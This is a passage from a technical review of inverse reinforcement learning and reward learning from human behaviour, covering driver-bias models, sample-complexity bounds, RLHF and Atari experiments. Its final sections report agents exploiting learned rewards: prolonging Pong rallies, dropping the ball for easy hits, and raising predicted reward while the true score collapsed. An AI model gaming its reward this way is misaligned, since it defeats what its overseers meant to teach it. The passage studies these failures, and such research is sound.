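A person can also plan well with an incomplete picture of the situation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who first decides which objects to think about. Including an object takes a little mental effort, but leaving it out may lead to a bad plan. Habits also affect the choice, so a driver from a warm place may tend to ignore ice. The driver then plans as if the ignored objects did not exist.

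Banerjee and colleagues gave the learner the true reward and had it infer the drivers' habits, which reverses the usual IRL problem. In a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, they simulated 1,000 drivers and sampled 125 trips from each. The learner recovered the habits concerning ice and cones well. It did worse with parked cars, because hitting one carries such a large penalty that even a driver with a strong habit of ignoring them usually takes them into account.

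The researchers also checked whether ordinary IRL could explain an inattentive driver's behaviour by inferring a different reward. They gave the learner the true reward but let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's noise and discounting. The best fit to 100 trips through one scenario wrongly included the ice bonus and still predicted the driving poorly. The inattentive driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the destination.

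The largest test used ten scenes of real traffic recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. The learner recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. The surrounding cars followed the paths of real vehicles, but a neural network drove the car under study, so the experiment provides little evidence about human attention.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred rewards from the behaviour of 52 people crossing a busy road in a simulator and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They started from adversarial IRL, in which one network learns to tell human actions from an agent's actions, and its output supplies the reward on which the agent trains. The standard version assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues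 instead trained four policies on a shared reward. Each policy added up rewards over a different length of time, from 2 to 10 steps for the pedestrians and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the drivers, and used a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another network set the mix of the four policies in each situation.

| Share of human actions predicted in unseen episodes | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
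| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed, limited horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Horizon that varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The gain over standard IRL is nine or ten percentage points, much larger than the gain Jacob and colleagues found in chess. Most of the gain for the pedestrians came from limiting the horizon at all, while most of the gain for the drivers came from letting the mix vary.

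The inferred goals changed much less than the predictions. Rewards from the new method correlated with those from standard IRL at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Two training runs of the new method agreed only slightly better with each other, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Better foresight seems to have improved the account of how people pursue their goals without much changing the account of what those goals are.

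Those goals were at least plausible. In each of ten road situations that Kim and colleagues compared, the learned reward favoured stepping forward over standing still, even though people stood still more often in six of them. One would expect this of pedestrians who want to cross and are waiting for a gap. Both simulators keep a score on which an agent could train directly, but Kim and colleagues judged their agents by how closely the agents matched people, so the results do not show whether the learned reward would produce a better pedestrian.

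### Learning the errors from data

All these methods require someone to choose the flaw in advance, and real people have many at once. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the demonstrator model instead. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy, so that its weights could represent whatever biases a person has.

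One version of the method starts with tasks whose rewards are known and trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on them. It then freezes the network and, for each new task, adjusts the reward until the network's output matches what the person did. The other version, which has no known rewards, first trains the network to plan optimally on simulated data, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Starting from optimal planning reflects the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

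Shah and colleagues tested both on 14×14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted ones, overconfident ones and ones that gave in to nearby temptations, with and without random noise. Each method learned from 8,000 demonstrated policies. They scored each method by the true reward that an optimal planner collects when it pursues the inferred reward, as a share of the most it could have collected.

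Averaged over all the demonstrators, the method that assumed optimal behaviour recovered 67% of the maximum reward, and the one that assumed Boltzmann noise recovered 80%. Learning the biases recovered 86% without known rewards and 90% with them. To make the comparison fair, all four methods used the same kind of network, which was an imperfect planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, exact calculation recovered 98%, and the learned versions only about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network as the planner outweighed the gain from learning the biases.

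Shah and colleagues' own figures suggest that, in these grids, allowing for random slips was far more important than allowing for psychological biases. Exact calculation took no account of bias, yet it also did well with demonstrators that had a systematic bias but no noise, recovering between 88% and 99%. It recovered only 9% when the demonstrator was noisy but unbiased. The likely reason, according to Shah and colleagues, is that an agent can do nearly as well as possible once it knows where the best square is, and a biased demonstrator that reaches that square reveals its location. Ignoring bias may do more harm in tasks where there is more to get wrong.

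Schwarzer and colleagues removed the demonstrator model. Their network receives examples of behaviour and predicts the reward in any state. It learns from earlier tasks where both the behaviour and the rewards are available. They proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction converges on the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. An agent that maximises this average does as well as the behaviour allows.

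The proof requires new behaviour to come from the same source as the training examples, but that behaviour need not be good. On Shah and colleagues' grids, a version of the method came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. Schwarzer and colleagues also used a simulated robot arm, for which they trained agents by RL on the inferred reward and on the true one. A score of 1 means the arm, or the object it had to move, reached the goal, and 0 means it got no closer.

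| Task and demonstration | Inferred reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point; the demonstrator circles a wrong position | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Pick up and place an object; the demonstrator circles a wrong position | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pick up and place an object; the demonstrator only gestures towards the goal | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Imitation and adversarial IRL, which assumes noisy rationality, both scored 0 or less in all three cases. Low scores are to be expected when the demonstrator only gestures and never picks anything up.

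The agents trained on inferred rewards came fairly close to those trained on true ones, but inferring the rewards used a lot of training data. The data covered 1,280 earlier tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards, or 12.8 million labels in all. With 80 tasks and 100 labels for each, the score for picking and placing fell from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labelled states missed places that the agent later explored, the inferred reward was sometimes wrongly high there, and the agent settled in those places. The demonstrations also came from scripts, so each type of bad behaviour was perfectly consistent.

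The labels supply information that behaviour alone cannot. For a robot arm they are easy to get, because a simulator can calculate them. To apply the method to what people want from a company or a city, someone would need thousands of examples in which the right goal was already known.

### Good predictions without a goal

Shah and colleagues also ran their second method without first training the network to plan optimally. When they moved the walls of the grid, this version predicted the demonstrators' actions better than any other. With an optimal demonstrator, for example, it predicted 72% of actions, against 64% for the version that had this training. But optimising the rewards it inferred achieved only about 3% of the maximum. This is an example of the non-identifiability problem, which makes accurate prediction a poor test of an inferred goal.

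Plain imitation also predicted people better than any of the reward-learning methods that Kim and colleagues tried. Inferring a reward may therefore make forecasts of human choices less accurate.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning a large language model on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur reads a description of an experiment and the choices so far, and predicts the next choice. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' hand-built models in nearly every experiment. Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers object that close prediction does not show that Centaur works as people do. They point out that it can recall strings of digits far longer than any person could remember. Even if Centaur works differently from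 people, Binz and colleagues can use it to improve simpler theories. Where a theory predicts worse than Centaur, they look at the difference to see what the theory has missed.

Centaur is difficult to use for the learned-reward route because it has no separate reward. Like Christiano's lookup table, it includes people's mistakes without marking them as mistakes. It also covers only the choices people make in a laboratory.

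### How hard were the tasks?

A simple noise model can be enough when the learner starts with a sensible idea of what people might want. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) taught a real robot arm household tasks from one to three human demonstrations. A model trained on images and text proposes possible goals, written as short programs. A planner then estimates how reasonable the demonstration would be if each goal were the real one, allowing for Boltzmann noise in both the choice of strategy and the movements. For example, few of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout, so a person who keeps it upright probably means to.

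In new rooms with new objects, the robot succeeded more often than systems that planned from an image-and-text model without this reasoning. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration and 28 points higher after three. The robot could only pick things up, move them and put them down. It planned its movements instead of training on a reward, so the experiment does not compare it with RL.

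| Study | Whose behaviour | Did the learner have to find the goal? | Result on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, driving | Simulated drivers | Yes | 0.86 to 0.98, normalised |
| Reddy and colleagues, grid | Simulated users | Yes | Accurate with corrected beliefs |
| Jacob and colleagues, chess | Human players | No, it was winning | None |
| Banerjee and colleagues, traffic | Simulated drivers | No, it was given | None |
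| Kim and colleagues, roads | 99 people | Yes | None |
| Shah and colleagues, grid | Simulated demonstrators | Yes | 86% to 90% of the maximum |
| Schwarzer and colleagues, robot arm | Scripts | Yes | 0.78 to 0.93, against 0.90 to 0.96 |
| Zandonati and colleagues, robot arm | Human operators | Yes, as a program | Task success only |

The hardest task on which these studies compared an inferred reward directly with RL on the true reward was moving a single object with a simulated arm, using scripted demonstrations. The hardest task for which they inferred a reward from real people's behaviour was crossing a simulated road within 30 seconds, with five possible actions. Both goals were simple enough for a designer to write down.

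## In theory, how much harder is it to learn a reward than to be given one?

Experiments on small tasks cannot show whether learning a reward inherently takes a lot of data or whether today's methods are just inefficient. Theorists address this by proving how much data any method would need. They usually assume that the model of the demonstrator is correct, which sets aside the problem of separating the demonstrator's mistakes from their goals.

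The sample complexity of a problem is the amount of data a learner needs to get within a chosen error ε of the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ. An upper bound is an amount that is enough for some method, and a lower bound is an amount below which every method fails on some problem. In the bounds below, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in a game. The example is a miniature Freeway with S = 100, A = 3 and H = 20, in which each step earns at most one point.

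An agent that sees its reward needs about H³SA/ε² games, a known result that Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use as their baseline in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* To come within one point of the best possible total, the agent would need 8,000 × 300, or 2.4 million, games. Such bounds leave out constants and logarithms and cover the worst possible game, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting training time.

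### Finding the rewards that fit an expert

Since many rewards can explain the same behaviour, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data it takes to find all of them. They assume that the expert always acts optimally. Every reward that fits then has the form

rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − Σₛ′ pₕ(s, a, s′) Vₕ₊₁(s′) − Cₕ(s, a)

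where h is the step, pₕ(s, a, s′) the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V any assignment of values to states. C is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. The terms in V are a kind of potential shaping, so they favour no policy over another. Only C gives the expert's actions an advantage. If C is zero everywhere, all policies score the same, and this useless reward fits too.

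The learner therefore needs to know which actions the expert takes and how the game responds to each action. In their main theorem, Metelli and colleagues assume that it already knows the expert's actions and can try any action in any state of a simulator. It has to produce a set of rewards in which every reward that fits has a close match, and which contains nothing far from a reward that fits. A close match differs by at most ε in every state. The number of trials this takes is about

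(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

Metelli and colleagues proved that no method can always succeed with fewer trials than this, and that trying everything equally often needs about this many. For miniature Freeway, with ε and δ both at 0.01, the first factor is 24 billion and the second is about 105, so the total is about 2.5 trillion trials. If the game works the same way at every step, H³ becomes H² and the total falls to about 126 billion.

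The extra S comes from looking for every reward at once. An agent with a known reward only has to predict how its actions affect one set of values V. The full set contains rewards for every possible V, so the learner must know the transition probabilities well enough to make that prediction for all of them.

Few real tasks come with a simulator that can start anywhere. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) uses recordings instead. Its method estimates p and the expert's actions, puts both into the formula above, and then subtracts a safety margin from each reward, with a larger margin where the recordings contain fewer examples. With high probability, this keeps each learned reward at or below the one it estimates, so the learned rewards don't encourage an agent to go to places missing from the recordings.

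If the recordings are complete games by the expert, the method needs about H³S × log N/ε² of them, where ε is the error in the total score and N is the number of candidate rewards the learner has to get right, counting near-identical ones once. With 100 candidates, log N is 4.6, and miniature Freeway needs 3.7 million recordings for an error of one point. With no restriction on the candidates, log N can reach roughly S, which raises the number of recordings to 80 million. Apart from log N, this is similar to the requirement for ordinary RL from recordings, so Zhao and colleagues call IRL "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. The true requirement may be lower, because their lower bound replaces log N with the smaller of S and A, which is 3 in this game, while log N can reach about 100. But an expert has to play all of these games, while an ordinary RL agent generates its own.

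Zhao and colleagues also analysed a learner that explores the game and asks what the expert would do. It needs about H⁴SA × log N/ε² games, but their proof applies only when ε is below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. In miniature Freeway, that threshold is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ of a point, so the formula is of little use for estimating how many games a realistic training run would need.

Every reward in the set makes the expert optimal in the game the expert played, so an agent trained on one of them in that game can at best match the expert. The learned reward is therefore more useful in a new environment. Zhao and colleagues proved that it still works there if the two environments are similar enough, and that the amount of data needed grows polynomially with their measures of how much the environments differ.

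In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each expert demonstration. A reward that has to explain behaviour in several environments is much less ambiguous than one that only has to explain it in one. The learner tries each available environment once, then keeps choosing the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. After n demonstrations, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly as 1/n, even in the worst of the available environments. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial round did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that rotated through the mazes did after 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other squares are worth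 the same.

More demonstrations in the old environments do not help if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that the old ones could not reveal, such as the value of a two-lane jump in Freeway.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

People can also judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, people compare two outputs and an agent trains on a reward that explains their choices. Wang and colleagues first consider the case in which a hidden reward r determines the answers. The probability that someone prefers game τ₁ to game τ₂ is

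P(τ₁ preferred) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))

where σ, the link function, turns a difference in reward into a probability. With the logistic function as σ, this is the Boltzmann formula from the choice between A and B, with b = 1.

Wang and colleagues place an interface between the people and any standard RL algorithm. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays one game at random, τ₀, as a reference.
2. The interface stores every reward function that is consistent with the answers so far.
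3. When the RL algorithm needs a reward for a game τ, the interface checks whether the stored functions roughly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns that number without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, people compare τ with τ₀ many times. Should 70% of the answers favour τ, the logistic function puts the difference at 0.85. The interface returns this as the reward and discards the functions that no longer fit.

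The same procedure works for comparisons of single steps. The RL algorithm runs unchanged, and because most RL algorithms tolerate small errors in the reward, it still needs about 2.4 million games in miniature Freeway, the same number as when it is given the reward.

Learning the reward also requires human answers. When people compare single steps, the interface needs about H²S²A²/(α²ε²) answers, where α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible differences in reward. If a step earns between 0 and 1, the logistic function gives an α of about 0.2, and miniature Freeway needs more than 900 million answers. Much of this number comes from treating the rewards for the 300 combinations of state and action as unrelated. If the reward is a weighted sum of five known features, 5² replaces (SA)² and the number falls to about 260,000. Cannell's observation that Atari rewards are simple functions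 of the screen is therefore also a reason to expect that learning them would take fewer answers.

Learning from comparisons of whole games can require far more data. Totals in a 20-step game can differ by 20 points, where the logistic function is nearly flat. Its slope there, α, is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so 1/α² is more than 10¹⁷. People almost always prefer the better game whether it leads by 19 points or 20, so their answers barely distinguish the two margins.

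### The RL problem inside every reward update

IRL can also require a lot of computation. Most practical methods search for a single reward through a game between two components. One picks the reward function under which the expert outscores the agent by the most, and the other trains the agent on that reward by RL. They repeat this until the expert no longer outscores the agent under any available reward function. Each round can therefore require solving a complete RL problem. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that this turns the relatively easy task of imitating an expert into a series of harder ones.

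*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a tree of choices in which only the leftmost path has a high reward. A standard RL agent has to try every path to learn that the others are bad. With three actions and 20 steps, there are 3²⁰ paths, or about 3.5 billion. Miniature Freeway avoids this problem because its paths keep returning to the same 100 states. But Swamy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, standard IRL needs a number of interactions proportional to Aᴴ, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps, even if the agent is allowed to score below the expert by up to half the maximum score.

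Their solution starts the learner in states from the expert's recordings. At first, these are states just before the end of a game, and the learner learns only the last move. It then starts one step earlier, tries different actions, and finishes the game with the move it has already learned. It repeats this back to the start of the game, so it never has to search the whole tree for the good path. Each stage takes about H³A²/ε² interactions, which is polynomial in H rather than exponential.

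The exponential speedup helps only in longer games. One early slip can take the agent to states the expert never visited, so an average error of ε per stage can lose up to εH² points over a game. To guarantee a loss of at most one point, ε has to be 1/H², which brings the total over all H stages to about A²H⁸ interactions. For 20 steps that is 230 billion interactions, more than it would take to try all 3.5 billion paths. At 100 steps, the new method needs about 10¹⁷ interactions, while the tree has 5 × 10⁴⁷ paths.

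In practice, Swamy and colleagues often start only half of the training runs from the expert's states, to limit the harm from early mistakes. On simulated walking and maze tasks, their method found good policies much faster than a strong standard method in four of five environments.

The learner must be able to start from any state, which is possible in most simulators but usually not in the real world. It must also be able to copy the expert, and a two-fingered gripper may be unable to copy a human hand. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) shows that when none of the learner's possible policies matches the expert's, no method can guarantee efficient IRL without further assumptions about the environment, even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

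### Experts who make mistakes

These theorems cover an easier problem than the one Christiano posed. Metelli and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues assume an optimal expert, so their methods would treat a Freeway player's late presses as deliberate. Swamy and colleagues count a learner as successful once it matches the expert, but Cannell wanted to surpass the expert. Sample complexity measures only how quickly a learner approaches what it could learn from unlimited data, and Christiano's puzzle remains even with unlimited data.

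*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and an agent that gives up some reward to vary its behaviour. It proves that the error falls as 1/n with n recordings, where earlier guarantees had it falling as 1/√n. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes ten times as many recordings instead of a hundred. The paper allows for an expert whom none of the available rewards explains, but in that case the learner converges on whichever reward leads to the closest imitation of that expert.

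Villin and colleagues also considered experts who depart from their model, for example by being noisier than the learner assumes. Their guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. This is less severe than Skalse and Abate's worst cases, probably in part because Villin and colleagues limit the size of the rewards in advance, which rules out rewards as extreme as 1,000 points for waiting on the kerb.

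*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to learn more than any demonstrator knows. The researchers state an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible score, and keep only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. In one test, on a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts, each simulated demonstrator knew one shortcut. The researchers checked how far the best policy under the true reward, which uses every shortcut, fell short of optimal under the learned reward. The gap was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20, so with 20 the learned reward came close to favouring a policy that nobody had demonstrated. The gap for a standard method that assumes noisy rationality stayed at about 0.55.

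This is nearer to what Christiano asked for, but the learner depends on the limits. Calculating how far a person falls short requires knowing the true reward. When the limits are unknown, the researchers suggest adjusting them by trial and error. Large environments are another obstacle. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) proves that finding all the rewards that fit a suboptimal expert can take at least as many queries to the expert as there are states, even in environments with a simple linear structure. That many queries is feasible with 400 squares, but not in Freeway, where each possible screen is a state.

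Learning from comparisons depends just as heavily on the model of the person. Wang and colleagues proved that the answers may not determine the best policy if the link function σ is unknown, even when there are only two candidates for it. Suppose people prefer A to B 95% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 98%. An agent can choose B or a gamble that gives A one time in four and C otherwise. Under the logistic function, A is 2.94 better than B and B is 0.85 better than C, so the gamble is worth 0.10 more than B. Another link function could fit the same answers with gaps of 2.25 and 1, which would make the gamble worth 0.19 less than B. People who never make mistakes cause the same problem, because their answers show only the order of A, B and C.

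Some preferences fit no reward at all, such as those of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For these, Wang and colleagues use people's judgements instead of a reward to look for a policy that is preferred to any other at least half the time. When only the final state matters, two copies of an RL algorithm can find this policy by competing against each other, with people judging the results. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) aims to extend earlier tight bounds for RLHF to cover such preferences.

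Recent work also allows for some wrong answers. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes a limit on the total amount by which answers from several sources depart from the ideal model, and gives upper and lower bounds on the agent's loss that grow with this total in the same way. A consistent bias would add to the total with every answer. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers feedback that is wrong in a particular subset of situations. With a limited number of queries, a learner cannot reliably tell apart two worlds that differ only in what is right in those situations. It can if something identifies those situations for it, but that amounts to knowing when people are reliable, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that no amount of observation can reveal this.

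## Have learned rewards matched the true score in video games and robotics?

Researchers have run several versions of Cannell's proposed Atari test, which compares training an agent on a reward inferred from expert play with training it to imitate the expert and with training it on the real score. The results depend heavily on how well the demonstrator played and on what the learner received besides recordings.

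### Inferring a reward from expert play alone

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, ran a test similar to Cannell's. They used adversarial IRL, which derives its reward from a network that classifies moves as the expert's or not. The method had worked on simulated robots, where 376 numbers describe the state of even a complicated humanoid, whereas an Atari agent's input is four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers.

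The method never beat random play on Atari when it was only minimally changed for video games. The judging network tended to memorise the recordings, so it often misclassified new games by the same expert as the agent's. Tucker and colleagues therefore trained it on many more samples of the agent's play and tried compressing each frame into a short description.

In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions then did about as well as the expert, though results varied widely. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the expert scored over 400 points. The agents trained on the learned reward accelerated and stayed on the road but kept hitting other cars and scored far below the expert.

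The expert in both games was an RL agent trained on the true score, so a learner that scored below the expert also scored below direct RL. The learner received eight of the expert's games and no other information about the goal. Tucker and colleagues noted that no IRL method had yet reached human level on Atari, while RL trained on the score beat people at 70% of the games.

Early methods did not reliably beat imitation either. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) tested GAIL, a close relative of adversarial IRL, on seven Atari games. Plain imitation outscored GAIL on five of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, imitation scored 30 and GAIL scored 0.3. The recordings came from partly trained agents rather than experts, so this was not quite Cannell's test.

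### Asking people which clip is better

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons instead of demonstrations, so there was no demonstrator for the agent to beat. They showed people pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward network to the answers, using the Boltzmann formula on the total reward in each clip and assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The agent trained on this reward while people compared clips of its latest behaviour.

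In many runs, a program replaced the people and always chose the clip that earned more true reward. These runs show how well a learner can reconstruct a reward from comparisons, but the program used the true reward to make those comparisons.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and hopping, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

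The Atari games were harder. With the program's answers, agents matched or came close to direct RL on Beam Rider and Pong. They learned more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert but eventually came close, and they never caught up on Breakout and Space Invaders. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, although each human result came from a single run. In Q*bert, the agent that learned from people never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

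In Enduro, however, an agent trained on human answers played better than one trained on the true score. The game gives points for passing cars, which an agent rarely does by pressing buttons at random. People rewarded any progress towards passing, so the agent had something to learn from much earlier. A different RL algorithm trained on the true score did about as well as the agent trained on human answers, so those answers mainly made up for one algorithm's poor exploration.

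### Adding recordings of an expert

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with recordings of an expert game tester. Their agent first learned to imitate the tester, then trained on a reward fitted to the comparisons. The recordings stayed in its training data throughout, and training penalised the agent whenever it rated another action above the tester's. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen.

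The table compares this agent with one that used the same algorithm but trained on the true score. The learned reward came from 6,800 comparisons, all answered by a program with access to the true score, and from some automatic comparisons that ranked the tester's clips above the agent's early play.

| Game | Tester's average | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
|---|---|---|---|
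| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward outscored those trained on the true score in Pong and Private Eye but did worse in the other seven games. They beat the tester's average in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, while agents trained on the true score beat it in those three games and Hero. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only for Pong and Enduro, and their Breakout scores varied widely between runs. The results here gave more support to Cannell's prediction that a learned reward would beat imitation. Agents that used both recordings and comparisons beat pure imitation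 in every game except Private Eye, though not always with the smaller sets of comparisons.

Ibarz and colleagues point out that the agent trained on the learned reward had less information than the one trained on the true score. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, or less than 1% of the 50 million steps in training. They argue that an agent that saw the true score on only 1% of its steps would do very badly, though they report no results for one. This is a good argument that their method uses scarce information well, but it does not show that the learned reward can compete with the true score, because a team with access to the score would use it on every step.

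Comparisons also give little information about how much better one outcome is than another, which mattered in Seaquest. The player commands a submarine that shoots enemies, collects divers and has to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues found that the comparisons did not capture how much more the divers were worth than the enemies. They had also replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, which the agent could more than offset by continuing to shoot instead of surfacing. The agent never learned to surface and scored 500.

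The choice of RL algorithm can matter as much as the reward. Ibarz and colleagues' agent, trained without any recordings, scored 1,600 on Enduro and 3,000 on Beam Rider. Christiano and colleagues' agent, which used a different algorithm and slightly fewer comparisons, scored 0 on Enduro and 10,000 on Beam Rider. A learned reward and a true score are therefore hard to compare unless the same algorithm trains on both.

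### When agents exploited the learned reward

In both projects, people or the program kept judging new clips while the agent trained. To test whether this was necessary, Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the network wrongly rated highly. Continued judging had prevented this in the original runs, because such behaviour soon appeared in the clips and the person or program judging them preferred other clips.

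Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table tennis video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

Human judges also caused problems. In Montezuma's Revenge, a person marked down clips in which the character died, although dying costs no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, a person cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more learned reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. These learned rewards did not match the game's score, but they did reflect what the person had rewarded. Ibarz and colleagues note that a person may want to teach something different from what the game scores.

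### Learning from ranked recordings

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that learns a reward from recordings of bad players. The recordings are ranked from worst to best, and T-REX searches for a reward whose total rises with the ranking. If three Freeway recordings contain 5, 12 and 20 crossings, a reward for each crossing would fit their order, and an agent trained on it would earn more reward by making more than 20.

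For every pair in which recording τⱼ ranks above recording τᵢ, T-REX adds this loss:

−log [ exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)) ]

where R(τ) is the sum of the learned rewards for all the states in τ. The fraction is the Boltzmann probability of preferring τⱼ. If the network gives the better recording a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 2, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it has the totals the wrong way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these losses.

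Rankings rule out several of the useless rewards that fit unranked behaviour. A reward of 0 everywhere gives either order of every pair a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69, and a reward that puts the recordings in the right order can achieve a lower loss. Reversing the sign of a correct reward reverses the order, which contradicts the rankings. Whoever ranks the recordings supplies the judgement of which behaviour is better, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone cannot supply.

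Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on raw images. For most games, Brown and colleagues therefore drew 6,000 pairs of short snippets and gave each snippet the rank of the recording it came from. In each pair, the snippet from the better recording started no earlier in the game than the other, which encourages a reward that grows as the game advances. They then trained an agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

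The recordings came from an RL agent saved at different stages of training on the true score, and the main experiments ranked the recordings by that score. The researchers also paid online workers to watch pairs of videos and say which showed better play. Depending on the game, the workers' majority choices agreed with the true score on 59% to 88% of pairs.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by workers |
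|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With true-score rankings, the agent beat the best recording in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. With the workers' rankings, it still beat the best recording in five. These are averages from the best of three training runs. T-REX also learned from recordings of human novices, ranked by score. It beat the best novice at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not at Ms Pacman or at Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0.

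T-REX's improvement over its demonstrators is what Cannell wanted, but the demonstrators were weak, and the agent that made the recordings could have improved by training longer on the score. The agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on the true score allow a loose comparison with direct RL. T-REX outscored them on only one of the seven games that appear in both studies, Q*bert. Those agents had expert recordings and used a different algorithm, so some of the gap may not be due to the reward.

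Even the Q*bert result is weak evidence of the reward's quality. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward predicted the true score poorly there. The agent did well because it discovered a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the recordings showed. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. T-REX fixes its reward before the agent starts training, so no one corrects such errors during training.

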